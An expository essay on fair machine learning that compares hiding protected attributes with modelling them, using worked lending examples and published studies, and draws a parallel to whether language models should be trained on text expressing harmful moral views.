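# Fairness Through Awareness and Unawareness as a Parallel for Harmful Moral Views in AI

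## The two fairness strategies and the argument drawn from them

Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how automated predictions about people come to disadvantage some groups, and what designers can do about it. Its standard cases are decisions on loans, jobs, parole and medical treatment. Most people's first idea is to withhold facts such as race or sex from the system. This often fails because the system can infer them from the remaining data. Few researchers now favour this approach, and they tend to prefer recording the facts and using them to find and correct unequal treatment.

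A similar dispute concerns large language models, which learn from human writing, some of it racist, misogynist or violent. Many developers remove such material before training. Others argue that a model familiar with harmful views is better able to recognise and reject them. This argument resembles what fairness researchers concluded about race and sex.

### A lending case

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its files on past borrowers list each person's income, repayment history, zip code and race, and whether they repaid the loan. A machine learning program uses patterns in these files to produce a model, a rule that turns a new applicant's details into a credit score. Race is a protected attribute, meaning a fact about a person that should not affect the decision, so the bank deletes the race column before training.

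In a segregated city, the zip code still indicates an applicant's race fairly well. If past borrowers from one group defaulted more often, perhaps because earlier lenders had offered them worse terms, the program will learn that certain zip codes predict default and will mark down everyone who lives there. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. The zip code has become a proxy, a permitted piece of information that correlates with a protected attribute and can substitute for it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses the same example and adds that a proxy may be a combination of features that each seem harmless on their own. Names can also be proxies. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) points out that they correlate strongly with gender and ethnicity, so an algorithm could infer either one from a name and use it. When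 other data contain the protected attribute in this way, it is redundantly encoded, and the information remains even after its column is deleted.

Redundant encoding makes discrimination possible but not certain. Tschantz distinguishes a correlation in the population ("Zip code is a proxy for race in lending") from what a particular model does ("The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race"). An auditor could find such correlations almost anywhere, but proxy discrimination generally also requires that the model use the correlated feature as a proxy.

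Fairness through unawareness aims to prevent discrimination by withholding the protected attribute from the model, for example by deleting its column from the dataset. In its strictest form, according to Rovatsos, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, the organisation may never collect the attribute. Kilbertus concludes that the approach "cannot reliably exclude" systematically biased outcomes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) similarly finds that unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient, since proxies for the attribute remain.

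Kilbertus notes that some researchers defend fairness through unawareness for certain settings, and that it is often said to avoid disparate treatment, the US legal term for decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute. Designers sometimes have no choice, because privacy rules, other legal constraints and the practical difficulties of data collection often make protected attributes unavailable. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) starts from this problem.

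### Three points at which a system can be aware

Awareness here means recording or modelling the protected attribute in order to measure or correct unfair treatment. This is broader than the meaning of "fairness through awareness" in the formal framework by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, where the phrase originated. A bank can use the attribute this way when it trains its model, decides on an applicant, or audits the results, and it can do so at one stage without doing so at the others.

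A program can use race during training even if the finished model does not. The designers might use the race column to impose a condition on training, such as that average scores should not differ greatly between groups, and then remove race from the inputs before the model scores anyone. Tschantz describes the underlying idea that training on a sensitive attribute may be acceptable even where classifying with it is not. Kilbertus observes that fair training typically needs the sensitive data, which puts it in tension with applicants' privacy.

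Awareness at the moment of decision means that the model takes the applicant's race or sex as an input. This form of awareness is the most open to a charge of disparate treatment, but it can help when the same evidence means different things for different people. For example, a gap in employment might be a weaker sign of financial trouble in a woman who has taken maternity leave than in other applicants. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) cites earlier medical research in which models that ignored group differences could be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that accounted for them.

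An audit examines decisions after they are made. The simplest kind compares approval rates by race. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) describes a more thorough one, again using a lender as the example. The lender removes race and gender from the inputs but keeps them in the original files. It then trains a second network, an "observer", to predict these protected attributes from the first network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the observer predicts them well, the paper infers that the scoring network has learned to discriminate by proxy. That inference is too quick because, by Tschantz's distinction, the observer's success shows only that race can be recovered from inside the network. It takes a further test to establish that the credit score depends on race.

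An audit of either kind requires someone to hold data on applicants' race, but that need not be the bank. Kilbertus developed cryptographic protocols that let outside parties check a model's fairness on encrypted data, so applicants do not disclose their race and the bank does not disclose its model. A bank could therefore use race to train its model, leave it out of its decisions, and submit to an audit that uses it. If a bank never records race and lets no one else record it, it will find it very hard to tell whether its remedy worked.

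### The counterparts in a language model

A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece, and becomes a base model that can continue almost any document in the manner of its author. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant with chosen behaviour, such as answering questions and declining dangerous requests. Much of post-training consists of fine-tuning, a more general term for further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

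Each point of awareness in lending has a rough counterpart in AI. Awareness in training corresponds to whether the training data include harmful documents and whether anything marks them as harmful. Awareness at the moment of decision corresponds to what the model represents internally while it composes an answer. A model trained on a great deal of racist writing might still not represent, in a given conversation, that race is at issue. The audit corresponds to a monitor, a separate program that checks what users ask and what the model replies.

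Monitors that detect hateful text also have to be trained on examples of it. Microsoft, in a research note on moderation tools, reports that the available datasets often miss the complexities of hate speech, because their examples are either too hard for the tools to learn from or too easy, full of slurs and profanity. Building a better monitor therefore requires collecting better examples of hateful writing. This complicates the choice between awareness and ignorance, because a developer could keep hateful text out of the main model's training and use it to train the monitor, much as a bank can make decisions without seeing protected attributes and then use those attributes to audit the decisions.

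For language models, the parallel concerns harmful moral perspectives rather than race and sex as such. A harmful moral perspective is a standpoint from which some serious wrong counts as permissible or good. Racial supremacism is the obvious example. Beyond offensive words, such a perspective includes assumptions about who matters, characteristic ways of explaining events, and conclusions its holders would draw about new cases.

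A person can understand a perspective without sharing it. A historian of racial supremacism can predict how a supremacist would argue about a new immigration law, and can recognise a supremacist essay that contains no slur. Modelling a perspective means being able to predict and recognise what its holders would say, while adopting it means acting on it. The same distinction applies to language models, but it is complicated by the fact that a base model predicting the next line of a supremacist pamphlet models the pamphlet's author by producing supremacist text. Researchers use the word persona for a character, with its values and manner, that a language model can write as. When a user asks for a villain's speech in a novel, the model uses a persona only within the fiction. An assistant that marks down job applicants because of their race, when nobody has asked it to play a part, has adopted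 the perspective in the sense of acting on it.

### The argument and its premises

With these terms the argument can take the following form.

1. Hiding a protected attribute leaves its influence in place, because proxies carry it. This is an empirical claim about data and decisions. It is true to different degrees in different settings, and where nothing correlates with the attribute it is false.
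2. Modelling the attribute allows people to measure unfair treatment and correct it. This too is empirical. "Allows" is the right word, since a bank that has the race column can also use it to discriminate.
3. Harmful moral perspectives are spread through human text, as race is spread through a lender's files. That such perspectives are widespread in text is an empirical matter. That they are spread in a relevantly similar way is a claim of likeness.
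4. A harmful perspective will therefore go on influencing a model whose developers tried to hide it, whereas a model that has learned the perspective can recognise and reject it. As an inference from the first three premises this rests on likeness, although experiments on language models can test it without any reference to lending.
5. So an AI should model harmful perspectives, and its developers should not try to keep it ignorant of them.

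The argument depends most on its fourth step, which a reader could doubt while accepting everything that fairness research has found about zip codes. The fifth step adds a judgement about risks, because knowledge that helps a model refuse a supremacist might also help it write for one.

The practice of filtering, which means removing unwanted documents from training data, gives some support to the third premise. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research with language models, warns that filters aimed at explicitly offensive language may miss subtle forms of implicit harm. Qureshi, summarising an interview with a researcher who studies how models pick up such traits, goes further and says that a model can combine individually harmless training examples with what it learned in pretraining, and infer a whole worldview from them. This resembles Tschantz's innocent-looking features that together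 make up a proxy. The resemblance is incomplete because the model's inference draws on prior knowledge, some of which a sufficiently thorough filter might have removed.

Leahy and Biderman (2021) defended the conclusion without using the fairness premises. They were leaders of EleutherAI, a research collective then building openly available language models, and their short essay, *The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values*, appeared in a volume published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in April 2021. They held that a model made dangerous by mere exposure to unethical content is "unacceptably dangerous and broken at its core". They wanted AI that could read all kinds of content, understand it and then decide to act ethically, as people can. They thought that learning more about unethical ideologies should improve a system's ability to act ethically and to fight such beliefs. They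 considered automatic filters and human moderation around a finished model useful as a temporary patch, but not a solution to the underlying problem.

Leahy and Biderman offered a standard for a good system and supported it by appealing to the example of human readers, without an experiment. A developer can accept that standard and still filter training data, because if existing models are broken in the sense they describe, a developer who has to release one has a reason to be careful about what goes into its training.

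Within fairness research, *Fairness through Difference Awareness* comes closest to the argument, extending the case for awareness to language models. It uses the term "difference unawareness" for a general inability to recognise meaningful differences between social groups. The paper criticises a benchmark on which a model scores well only if its answers show no age or gender preference in dating. It also criticises the habit of ignoring that a statement about a stereotyped group can do more harm than the same statement about another group. To judge that harm, a model presumably has to represent the stereotype, which is a step towards modelling the outlook behind it. However, the paper is about social groups and does not extend the case to moral perspectives, and Leahy and Biderman do not invoke the finding about proxies. The five steps above are therefore drawn from separate literatures,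 and no single author appears to have defended them as a whole.

### The case for leaving harmful text out

The opposing intuition, which has a good deal of force, is that a model cannot reproduce what it never learned. A base model is trained entirely to imitate text, so the most direct way to prevent it from imitating a supremacist pamphlet would seem to be to leave the pamphlet out of the training data. Later training may only teach the assistant to hold back what it has learned, and a clever user may get around that. The intuition also matches how developers describe the problem. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) states that models trained on unfiltered web text acquire prejudices and harmful views from it, and reports that filtering the text made a model less likely to generate harmful output, with a marginal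 drop in performance on standard tests.

This is close to the mainstream position. Although *Ethics Whitepaper* warns about subtle harms, it calls some cleaning of offensive material out of training data "vital". In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and describe filtering as crucial to safe models. They also tested the filtering strategies they had collected and found that the filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data. One reason, mentioned in *Ethics Whitepaper*, is that automatic filters tend to discard non-standard varieties such as African American English as irrelevant.

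The argument for awareness concerns recognizing harmful content as much as not producing it, so a lower rate of harmful output does not contradict it. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, cite research in which filtering toxic text out of the training data left a model worse at identifying toxic language. If this holds generally, such a filter can make a model less likely to write hateful text unprompted but also less able to recognize it in other people's writing.

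## Formal results on hiding and using a protected attribute

### The lending case in numbers

Simple arithmetic can partly show how much influence an attribute keeps after it is deleted. In an invented lending example, groups A and B are the same size and repay their loans equally well. In the past, loan officers approved 70% of applicants from A and 40% from B, and nothing except group affected their decisions. The town has two postcodes. Nine in ten members of A live in the first, and nine in ten of B in the second. The bank now deletes the group column and trains a model to predict past approvals from postcode alone.

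In the first postcode, 90% of applicants belong to A and 10% to B, so the past approval rate there was 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67. In the second postcode it was 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.43. The model has only the postcode to use, so it gives each applicant their postcode's past rate. Members of A therefore score 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.646 on average, and members of B score 0.454. Deleting the column narrows the gap between the groups from 0.30 to 0.192.

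If the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 0.5, it approves everyone in the first postcode and no one in the second, so it approves 90% of A and 10% of B. That is a gap of 80 percentage points, compared with 30 under the old loan officers. The officers' prejudice made approval more or less likely, but they still approved and refused some people in both groups, whereas a cut-off gives everyone on the same side of it the same decision.

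Postcode itself had no effect on the officers, but the model assigns it a difference of 0.24. This is the group effect of 0.30 multiplied by 0.8, the difference between the two postcodes in the share of residents who belong to A. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the usual remedy is to include the omitted variable. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to do this without using the variable in the decisions.

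The bank fits a model with both columns. Because one in ten members of each group lives in the postcode where most of the other group lives, the program can compare A with B inside a single postcode. It finds a difference of 0.30 in each postcode, and no difference between postcodes within a group. The fitted score is 0.40, plus 0.30 for members of A, plus nothing for postcode. The bank then scores every new applicant with the population average in place of their group, which gives 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55 for everyone. The bank needs the group column to fit the model but never has to ask new applicants which group they belong to.

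| Model, with a cut-off of 0.5 | Average score, A | Average score, B | Approved, A | Approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions by loan officers | – | – | 70% | 40% |
| Postcode only | 0.646 | 0.454 | 90% | 10% |
| Both columns, used as fitted | 0.70 | 0.40 | 100% | 0% |
| Both columns, group averaged out | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% | 100% |

In real data, a postcode might also help predict repayment in its own right. A ban on postcodes would discard that information, while Pope and Sydnor claim that their method removes the proxy effect and predicts better than a ban. In legal scholarship, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) take up this idea. Their possible remedies for proxy discrimination include a duty to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables and a duty to collect and disclose data on membership of protected classes.

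The repair depends on several assumptions. The most obvious is that somebody recorded each past applicant's group. Postcode must also be an imperfect proxy for group. If every member of A lived in the first postcode and every member of B in the second, no amount of data could separate the two effects. With only a handful of exceptions, the estimate would be unreliable.

The group effect must also be the same in every postcode. If the officers had approved 70% of A's members in both postcodes, but 60% of B's in the first and 40% in the second, averaging over the groups would give 0.65 in the first and 0.55 in the second. A would still have an advantage because most of its members live in the first postcode.

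A further assumption is that earlier discrimination has not affected the remaining columns. If it had lowered the recorded incomes of B, the repaired model would still give income its full weight. The example also assumes that the groups repay equally well, so the whole group effect is prejudice. If the groups did differ in repayment, the same procedure would average out that difference too. Whether it should is a policy question that can't be resolved by the method itself.

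### Awareness as knowledge of who is alike

The phrase "fairness through awareness" comes from a different line of work. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formalizes the principle that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. Its framework needs a similarity metric, a function d that gives every pair of applicants a distance. A distance of 0 means two people are alike for this decision, and 1 means they are entirely unlike.

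A classifier M then gives each applicant x a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, written Mx, instead of a flat yes or no. The central requirement is a Lipschitz condition, the mathematical name for a limit on how fast an output may change as its input changes:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of applicants x and y.

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a loan that the bank either grants or refuses, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. The chances of two people at distance 0.1 may then differ by at most 10 percentage points, and two people at distance 0 must have the same chance. The probabilities matter because a rule that only answered yes or no would have to give the same answer to any two people at a distance of less than 1.

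Many classifiers can satisfy the condition, and the bank may choose the one that minimises its expected loss. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, because the unknowns are each applicant's probabilities, the expected loss is a weighted sum of them, and the fairness conditions are linear inequalities. For example, two applicants might be at distance 0.2, with the bank losing 1 if it refuses the first and 2 if it approves the second. Without the condition, the bank would approve the first, refuse the second, and lose nothing. Under the condition, its best choice is to approve the first with probability 0.2 and always refuse the second, for an expected loss of 0.8. A solution always exists because giving everyone the same chance satisfies the condition, although the bank may find that solution nearly useless.

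Dwork and colleagues say the "awareness" in their title comes from the metric. The classifier must be aware of which people are similar for the task. This is different from having a column for race, though a good metric will often need to use group membership. In one of their examples, a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering while the rest of society steers its own towards finance. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting for economics will pick the wrong members of the minority, even if it picks the right number of them. Dwork and colleagues attribute this error to ignoring group membership. A metric that placed the minority's engineers close to the majority's economists would avoid it.

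In the lending case, whether a rule meets the condition depends on the metric. If distance reflects the chance of repayment, all applicants are at distance 0 from each other, and a rule that approves one postcode and refuses the other violates the condition as badly as any rule could. If a regulator carelessly supplied a metric that put the two postcodes at distance 1, the same rule would meet it.

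Dwork and colleagues assume that someone outside supplies the metric. They envisage a public metric, open to revision, that a regulator imposes or a civil rights organisation proposes, and they call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that machine learning could estimate distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups, which are the ones at issue in a complaint of discrimination, may need human insight.

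Later work has eased this difficulty without removing it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) keeps the metric and acknowledges that a nuanced metric may require human input. It also notes that no method that learns from a sample of pairs can guarantee the condition for the whole population, so it provides a weaker guarantee. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. In *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, the statistical task begins only after someone outside the model has decided which characteristics are sensitive. Identifying harmful moral views also requires an outside standard, which is harder to set.

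Dwork and colleagues also considered a simpler definition, statistical parity, under which each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. They argued that it is not sufficient on its own, because a malicious bank could satisfy it by lending to members of the minority who cannot repay, and then cite their defaults as grounds for future refusals. They proved that under the Lipschitz condition, the gap in approval rates between two groups is never larger than the Earthmover distance between them, which is the average distance the members of one group would have to move for it to coincide with the other. Groups that are similar under the metric will therefore have similar approval rates. The condition permits a wide gap between dissimilar groups, and for this case they also offer a modified program that enforces parity between groups while keeping the condition within each.

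### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods that use race or sex only in training. They argue that this compromise between awareness and blindness gives up the benefits of using the attribute openly without achieving real blindness.

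Their first argument concerns full redundant encoding, where some calculation g recovers the group z exactly from the permitted columns x. In that case, any rule f(x, z) that takes the group as an input can be replaced by a rule f(x, g(x)) that does not. The second rule is formally blind but makes the same decisions. They grant that perfect encoding is unlikely in practice, but they think the argument should make lawyers hesitate before giving the blind rule better legal standing.

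When the other features only partly encode the protected attribute, a blind rule is provably never more accurate than the best rule that reads the attribute and approves the same share of each group. A designer who can read the attribute can rank the members of each group by their estimated chance of success and set a separate threshold for each group, so that the most promising people in both are approved. A designer who can't read it has to reach the same shares by rewarding features that correlate with membership of the disadvantaged group, which distorts the ranking within each group.

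A simulation with 2,000 invented job candidates shows the scrambling. Past hiring depended only on experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women, and women tended to have longer hair. When Lipton and colleagues applied an existing method of this type to equalise hiring rates, it came very close by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men whose experience would not have got them the job.

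They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other columns barely revealed sex. A model that predicted sex from them scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Even so, the method changed 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose files resembled men's. Women's admission rate rose from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the highest the method could achieve. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss in accuracy of less than 1%.

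Five women is a small number and the bias was artificial, so the comparison on public data is more informative. In a standard income dataset, an ordinary model classed women as high earners at 31% of the rate for men. The figure was 29% with the method that used sex only in training, and 52.9% with separate thresholds, with no further loss of accuracy.

The paper notes two qualifications. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of how the data arise, and unbalanced or unrepresentative samples can make good thresholds hard to find. Separate thresholds also openly treat groups differently, which some people consider discrimination in itself, and their legal status is disputed. A legislator can therefore use the result to see what is lost by ignoring the protected attribute, under one definition of fairness, but must still decide whether that loss is acceptable.

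### How adding race can serve accuracy and equity together

In the results so far, equity and accuracy appear to trade off, and awareness makes the tradeoff less severe. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) go further and argue that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses its predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds, but not the prediction function itself. In an empirical example on college admissions, they find that including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

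An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose that members of group A usually receive private coaching for the entrance test and members of group B do not. An applicant from A with a score of 620 has a 62% chance of graduating, and an applicant from B with a score of 600 has a 70% chance, because the same score indicates more ability when the applicant has had no coaching. If a college has one place left and doesn't know the applicants' groups, it will choose the applicant with the higher score. If it knows their groups, it will choose the applicant from B, which increases both the number of students admitted from the disadvantaged group and the expected number of graduates. Knowing the group improves the prediction only when the evidence, in this case the test score, means different things in different groups.

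*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) extends the claim to biased data. It shows that a social planner who builds the algorithm herself should train it the same way however much she cares about equity, because biased data are still worth using if they carry some signal. It matters who builds the algorithm. In the lending case, the model fitted with both columns is a starting point for a repair, but a bank that applies it unchanged approves all of A and none of B.

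Unawareness can also leave everyone worse off. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, model a bank that maximises revenue under rules set by a regulator. In one of their constructions, requiring unawareness leads the bank to stop lending to either group.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. The bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 from each default, so it lends only where the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. Groups A and B are the same size, and half of each is self-employed and half salaried. In A, the self-employed repay 90% of the time and the salaried 30%. In B, these rates are reversed. If the bank knows each applicant's group, it lends to half of each group and earns an average of 0.35 per applicant. If the regulator hides the group, the self-employed and the salaried both appear to repay 60% of the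 time. That is below two thirds, so the bank stops lending to both groups and earns nothing.

Such complete reversals are presumably rare, and the example proves only that they are possible. Ben-Porat and colleagues also show that a constraint which does use the attribute can hurt the disadvantaged group. In another of their examples, two thirds of the advantaged group and one third of the disadvantaged group receive loans. The regulator then requires the bank to approve borrowers who will repay at the same rate in both groups. The bank already approves all such borrowers in the disadvantaged group and six sevenths of those in the advantaged group. The cheapest way to comply is to lend less to the disadvantaged group, so the share of that group receiving loans falls from one third to two sevenths. The regulator had the group data but chose the wrong measure of welfare. Ben-Porat and colleagues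 prove that this kind of constraint cannot hurt the disadvantaged group as long as the regulator's measure correctly identifies which group is disadvantaged.

### When leaving the attribute out reduces discrimination

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) is the most developed recent defence of blindness. Model multiplicity means that many models can fit the same data about equally well yet decide differently about particular people. If two models are equally accurate, there is a good case for choosing the one that leaves a smaller gap between groups, and US discrimination law may require that choice in some settings.

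The defence depends on people near the cut-off. Suppose an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying. Approval has a 52% chance of being the right decision and refusal 48%, so refusing the applicant instead of approving them lowers the chance of a correct decision by only 4 percentage points. For an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying, the drop is 90 points. In general, choosing the decision less likely to be right lowers the chance of a correct decision by twice the distance between the applicant's chance of repaying and 50%. If every applicant's chance is at least 5 percentage points from 50%, a model that is one percentage point less accurate than the best possible model can differ from it on up to 10% of applicants. Changing decisions near the cut-off can therefore shift a group's approval rate substantially with little change in accuracy.

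Höltgen and Oliver add that logistic regression, a very common type of model, tends to widen gaps when it includes the group column. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The group column adds the same amount to every member's total. Because the curve is steepest in the middle, an amount that moves one person from 0.90 to 0.95 will move another from 0.50 to 0.68. A term needed to fit an overall difference between groups therefore has its largest effect at the cut-off, where decisions change.

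They illustrate this with census data from New York and a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. With education and sex as inputs, the model predicted this for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. With education alone, it did so for 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because a larger share of the women had advanced degrees. Removing sex lowered accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.9%. In fuller tests on US income, US employment and Swiss unemployment records, with two types of model, removing the protected attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%. It reduced the gap in favourable decisions by 15% to 80%, and by around 20% where the attribute was race in the US data.

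Austria's employment service designed a system to sort job seekers by their prospects and to withhold expensive training from those with the worst. The published model lowered women's scores for being women, and placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest category. Its defenders said it reflected real chances in the labour market. The Austrian data were not available, so Höltgen and Oliver built an approximation on the Swiss records. With logistic regression, leaving gender out reduced the difference between men and women from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points and did not change how well the model ranked people by risk. With gradient-boosted decision trees, a more flexible model, the difference fell from 4.4 to 1.6 points and the ranking became very slightly worse.

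These findings and those of Lipton and colleagues rest on different comparisons, which is why they seem to conflict. The theorem about thresholds compares blindness with the best use of the attribute by someone trying to equalise outcomes. The 2025 results compare it with a model that takes the attribute as one more input, with no attempt to equalise outcomes. The lending case contains both comparisons. Hiding the group column leaves a gap of 80 points, compared with 100 points when the column is used as fitted and zero after the repair. Höltgen and Oliver did not test unawareness against corrections such as separate thresholds, and they state that unawareness does not suffice for fairness. They recommend trying both kinds of model and requiring a reason for including a protected attribute. That seems to be the right default for an institution that does not intend to correct anything.

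### What the proofs take as given

Most of these results measure accuracy against a recorded outcome, which may be the product of discrimination, and no theorem about thresholds or metrics can determine which outcome a model should predict. In the lending case, the model that uses the group column, left as fitted, matches the old loan officers' decisions 65% of the time, the postcode model 62%, and the repaired model, which approves everyone, 55%. A test of accuracy would therefore rank last the only one of the three that treats equally reliable borrowers equally. If the bank had trained on repayment instead of approval, there would have been no group difference to learn.

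A proof also cannot establish how strong proxies are in practice, which has to be measured in each setting. The 90% match between postcode and group was invented to make the arithmetic vivid, and the admissions data that Lipton and colleagues used predicted sex only a little better than chance.

The models also hold people's behaviour fixed. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), object that work of this kind tends to ignore both the causes of a disparity and the consequences of the remedy. In their example of graduate admissions, a method that ignores gender at the moment of decision may equalise admissions of men and women by favouring subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning, where men are more common. Because applicants respond to incentives, rewarding women for staying out of male-dominated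 subfields may in time deepen the segregation that the policy was meant to offset.

The theorems in favour of awareness describe what a well-intentioned decision-maker could do with the attribute. How lenders use it in practice depends on the law, competition and their own aims, and evidence about this has to come from institutions that have hidden the attribute or begun to collect it.

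## What happened when institutions hid the attribute

### Models trained without the attribute

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested fairness methods on four practical problems rather than the handful of public datasets researchers usually use. They had worked on three of the problems with government agencies. For the fourth, they used public records from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for money for classroom projects. In each problem an organisation can help only a limited number of people, buildings or projects, so a model ranks the candidates by risk and the organisation works from the top of the list.

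Lamba and colleagues judged fairness by recall, the share of cases in need that reach the list. If a list included 40% of the white residents who will go to jail within a year but only 20% of the Black residents who will, Black residents in need would be half as likely to be offered help. Models built only for accuracy produced disparities of 30% to 100% in all four problems. The researchers then removed the protected attribute and retrained the models.

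| What the model ranks | What it predicts | Protected attribute | Effect of removing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of Johnson County, Kansas, with past mental health needs and a recent jail stay | Return to jail within 12 months | Race | Slightly less fair on average |
| Apartment blocks and similar housing in San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | Median income | No change in fairness or accuracy |
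| School students in El Salvador | Not returning the next year | Age relative to grade | Somewhat fairer, moderately less accurate |
| Classroom projects on DonorsChoose | Not fully funded within four months | Poverty level | Somewhat fairer |

Removing the attribute helped in two of the four problems but did not close the gap in either. In the Kansas problem, the only one that involves race, removal made the models slightly worse. The researchers ran all these models on past records, so the results show what a model would have recommended, not what any agency did. Still, a designer looking at the four problems beforehand would have had no obvious way to predict which two would improve.

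The method that worked on every problem was to set a separate threshold for each group, which equalized recall without changing the total number of places. In the paper's example, a programme with 100 places might give 75 to Black residents and 25 to white residents. Lamba and colleagues calculated the split on one period's data and applied it to the next. This removed most or all of the disparity in each problem, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They suggest the loss was small because places were scarce. When far more people need help than can get it, many different lists are about equally accurate, and some are fairer than others.

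Separate thresholds require the organisation to know each person's group when it decides, which is the most contested form of awareness. Less direct uses of the attribute did worse. A method that used it only during training reduced the disparities slightly in three problems and increased them in the fourth. Lamba and colleagues think this happened because the method equalises errors around an ordinary yes-or-no cut-off, while these organisations choose a short list from the top. They also tried measuring the disparity of many finished models and picking a fair one. On DonorsChoose this removed the disparity but cut the model's precision by nearly half, and in Kansas a large disparity remained even after a big loss of precision.

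In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) found that deletion had even less effect. They removed the columns for sex, race or age from five of the standard datasets, which cover income, reoffending, heart disease and two kinds of credit, and their measures of bias barely changed. These measures compare errors across groups, for instance how often the model correctly identifies high earners among men and among women. Höltgen and Oliver's larger reductions concern the share of each group that receives a favourable decision, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

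Chakraborty and colleagues first suspected that other columns were acting as proxies for the hidden attribute. They checked for correlations between columns, decided that these were not the source of the bias, and blamed prejudice in the recorded outcomes. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model without the attribute can reproduce prejudice against one group only through proxies, and a check for simple correlations may miss a proxy formed by several columns together.

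Their own remedy uses the attribute to clean the training data. They train one model on each group, compare the two models' predictions for every past case, and discard the cases on which the models disagree. They then tune a final model for both accuracy and fairness. On the income data, this cut the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model identified from 30 percentage points to 3, but the overall share identified fell from 42% to 24%. On the reoffending data, the corresponding gap by race grew from 9 points to 13, so using the attribute did not guarantee a fairer result.

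### A health algorithm that excluded race

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and primary care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but its designers had deliberately excluded race. The researchers matched its scores to hospital records in which 6,079 patients had identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as White.

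Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The bias arose because the algorithm's designers wanted to find patients who needed care but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including obstacles to reaching care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

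The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs by race would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the bias because they had records of race and a separate measure of health.

To measure the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, which no hospital put into practice, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

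To repair the model, the researchers left race out of the inputs and changed what the model predicted. When they trained a new model to predict total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. When they used the same inputs to predict active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

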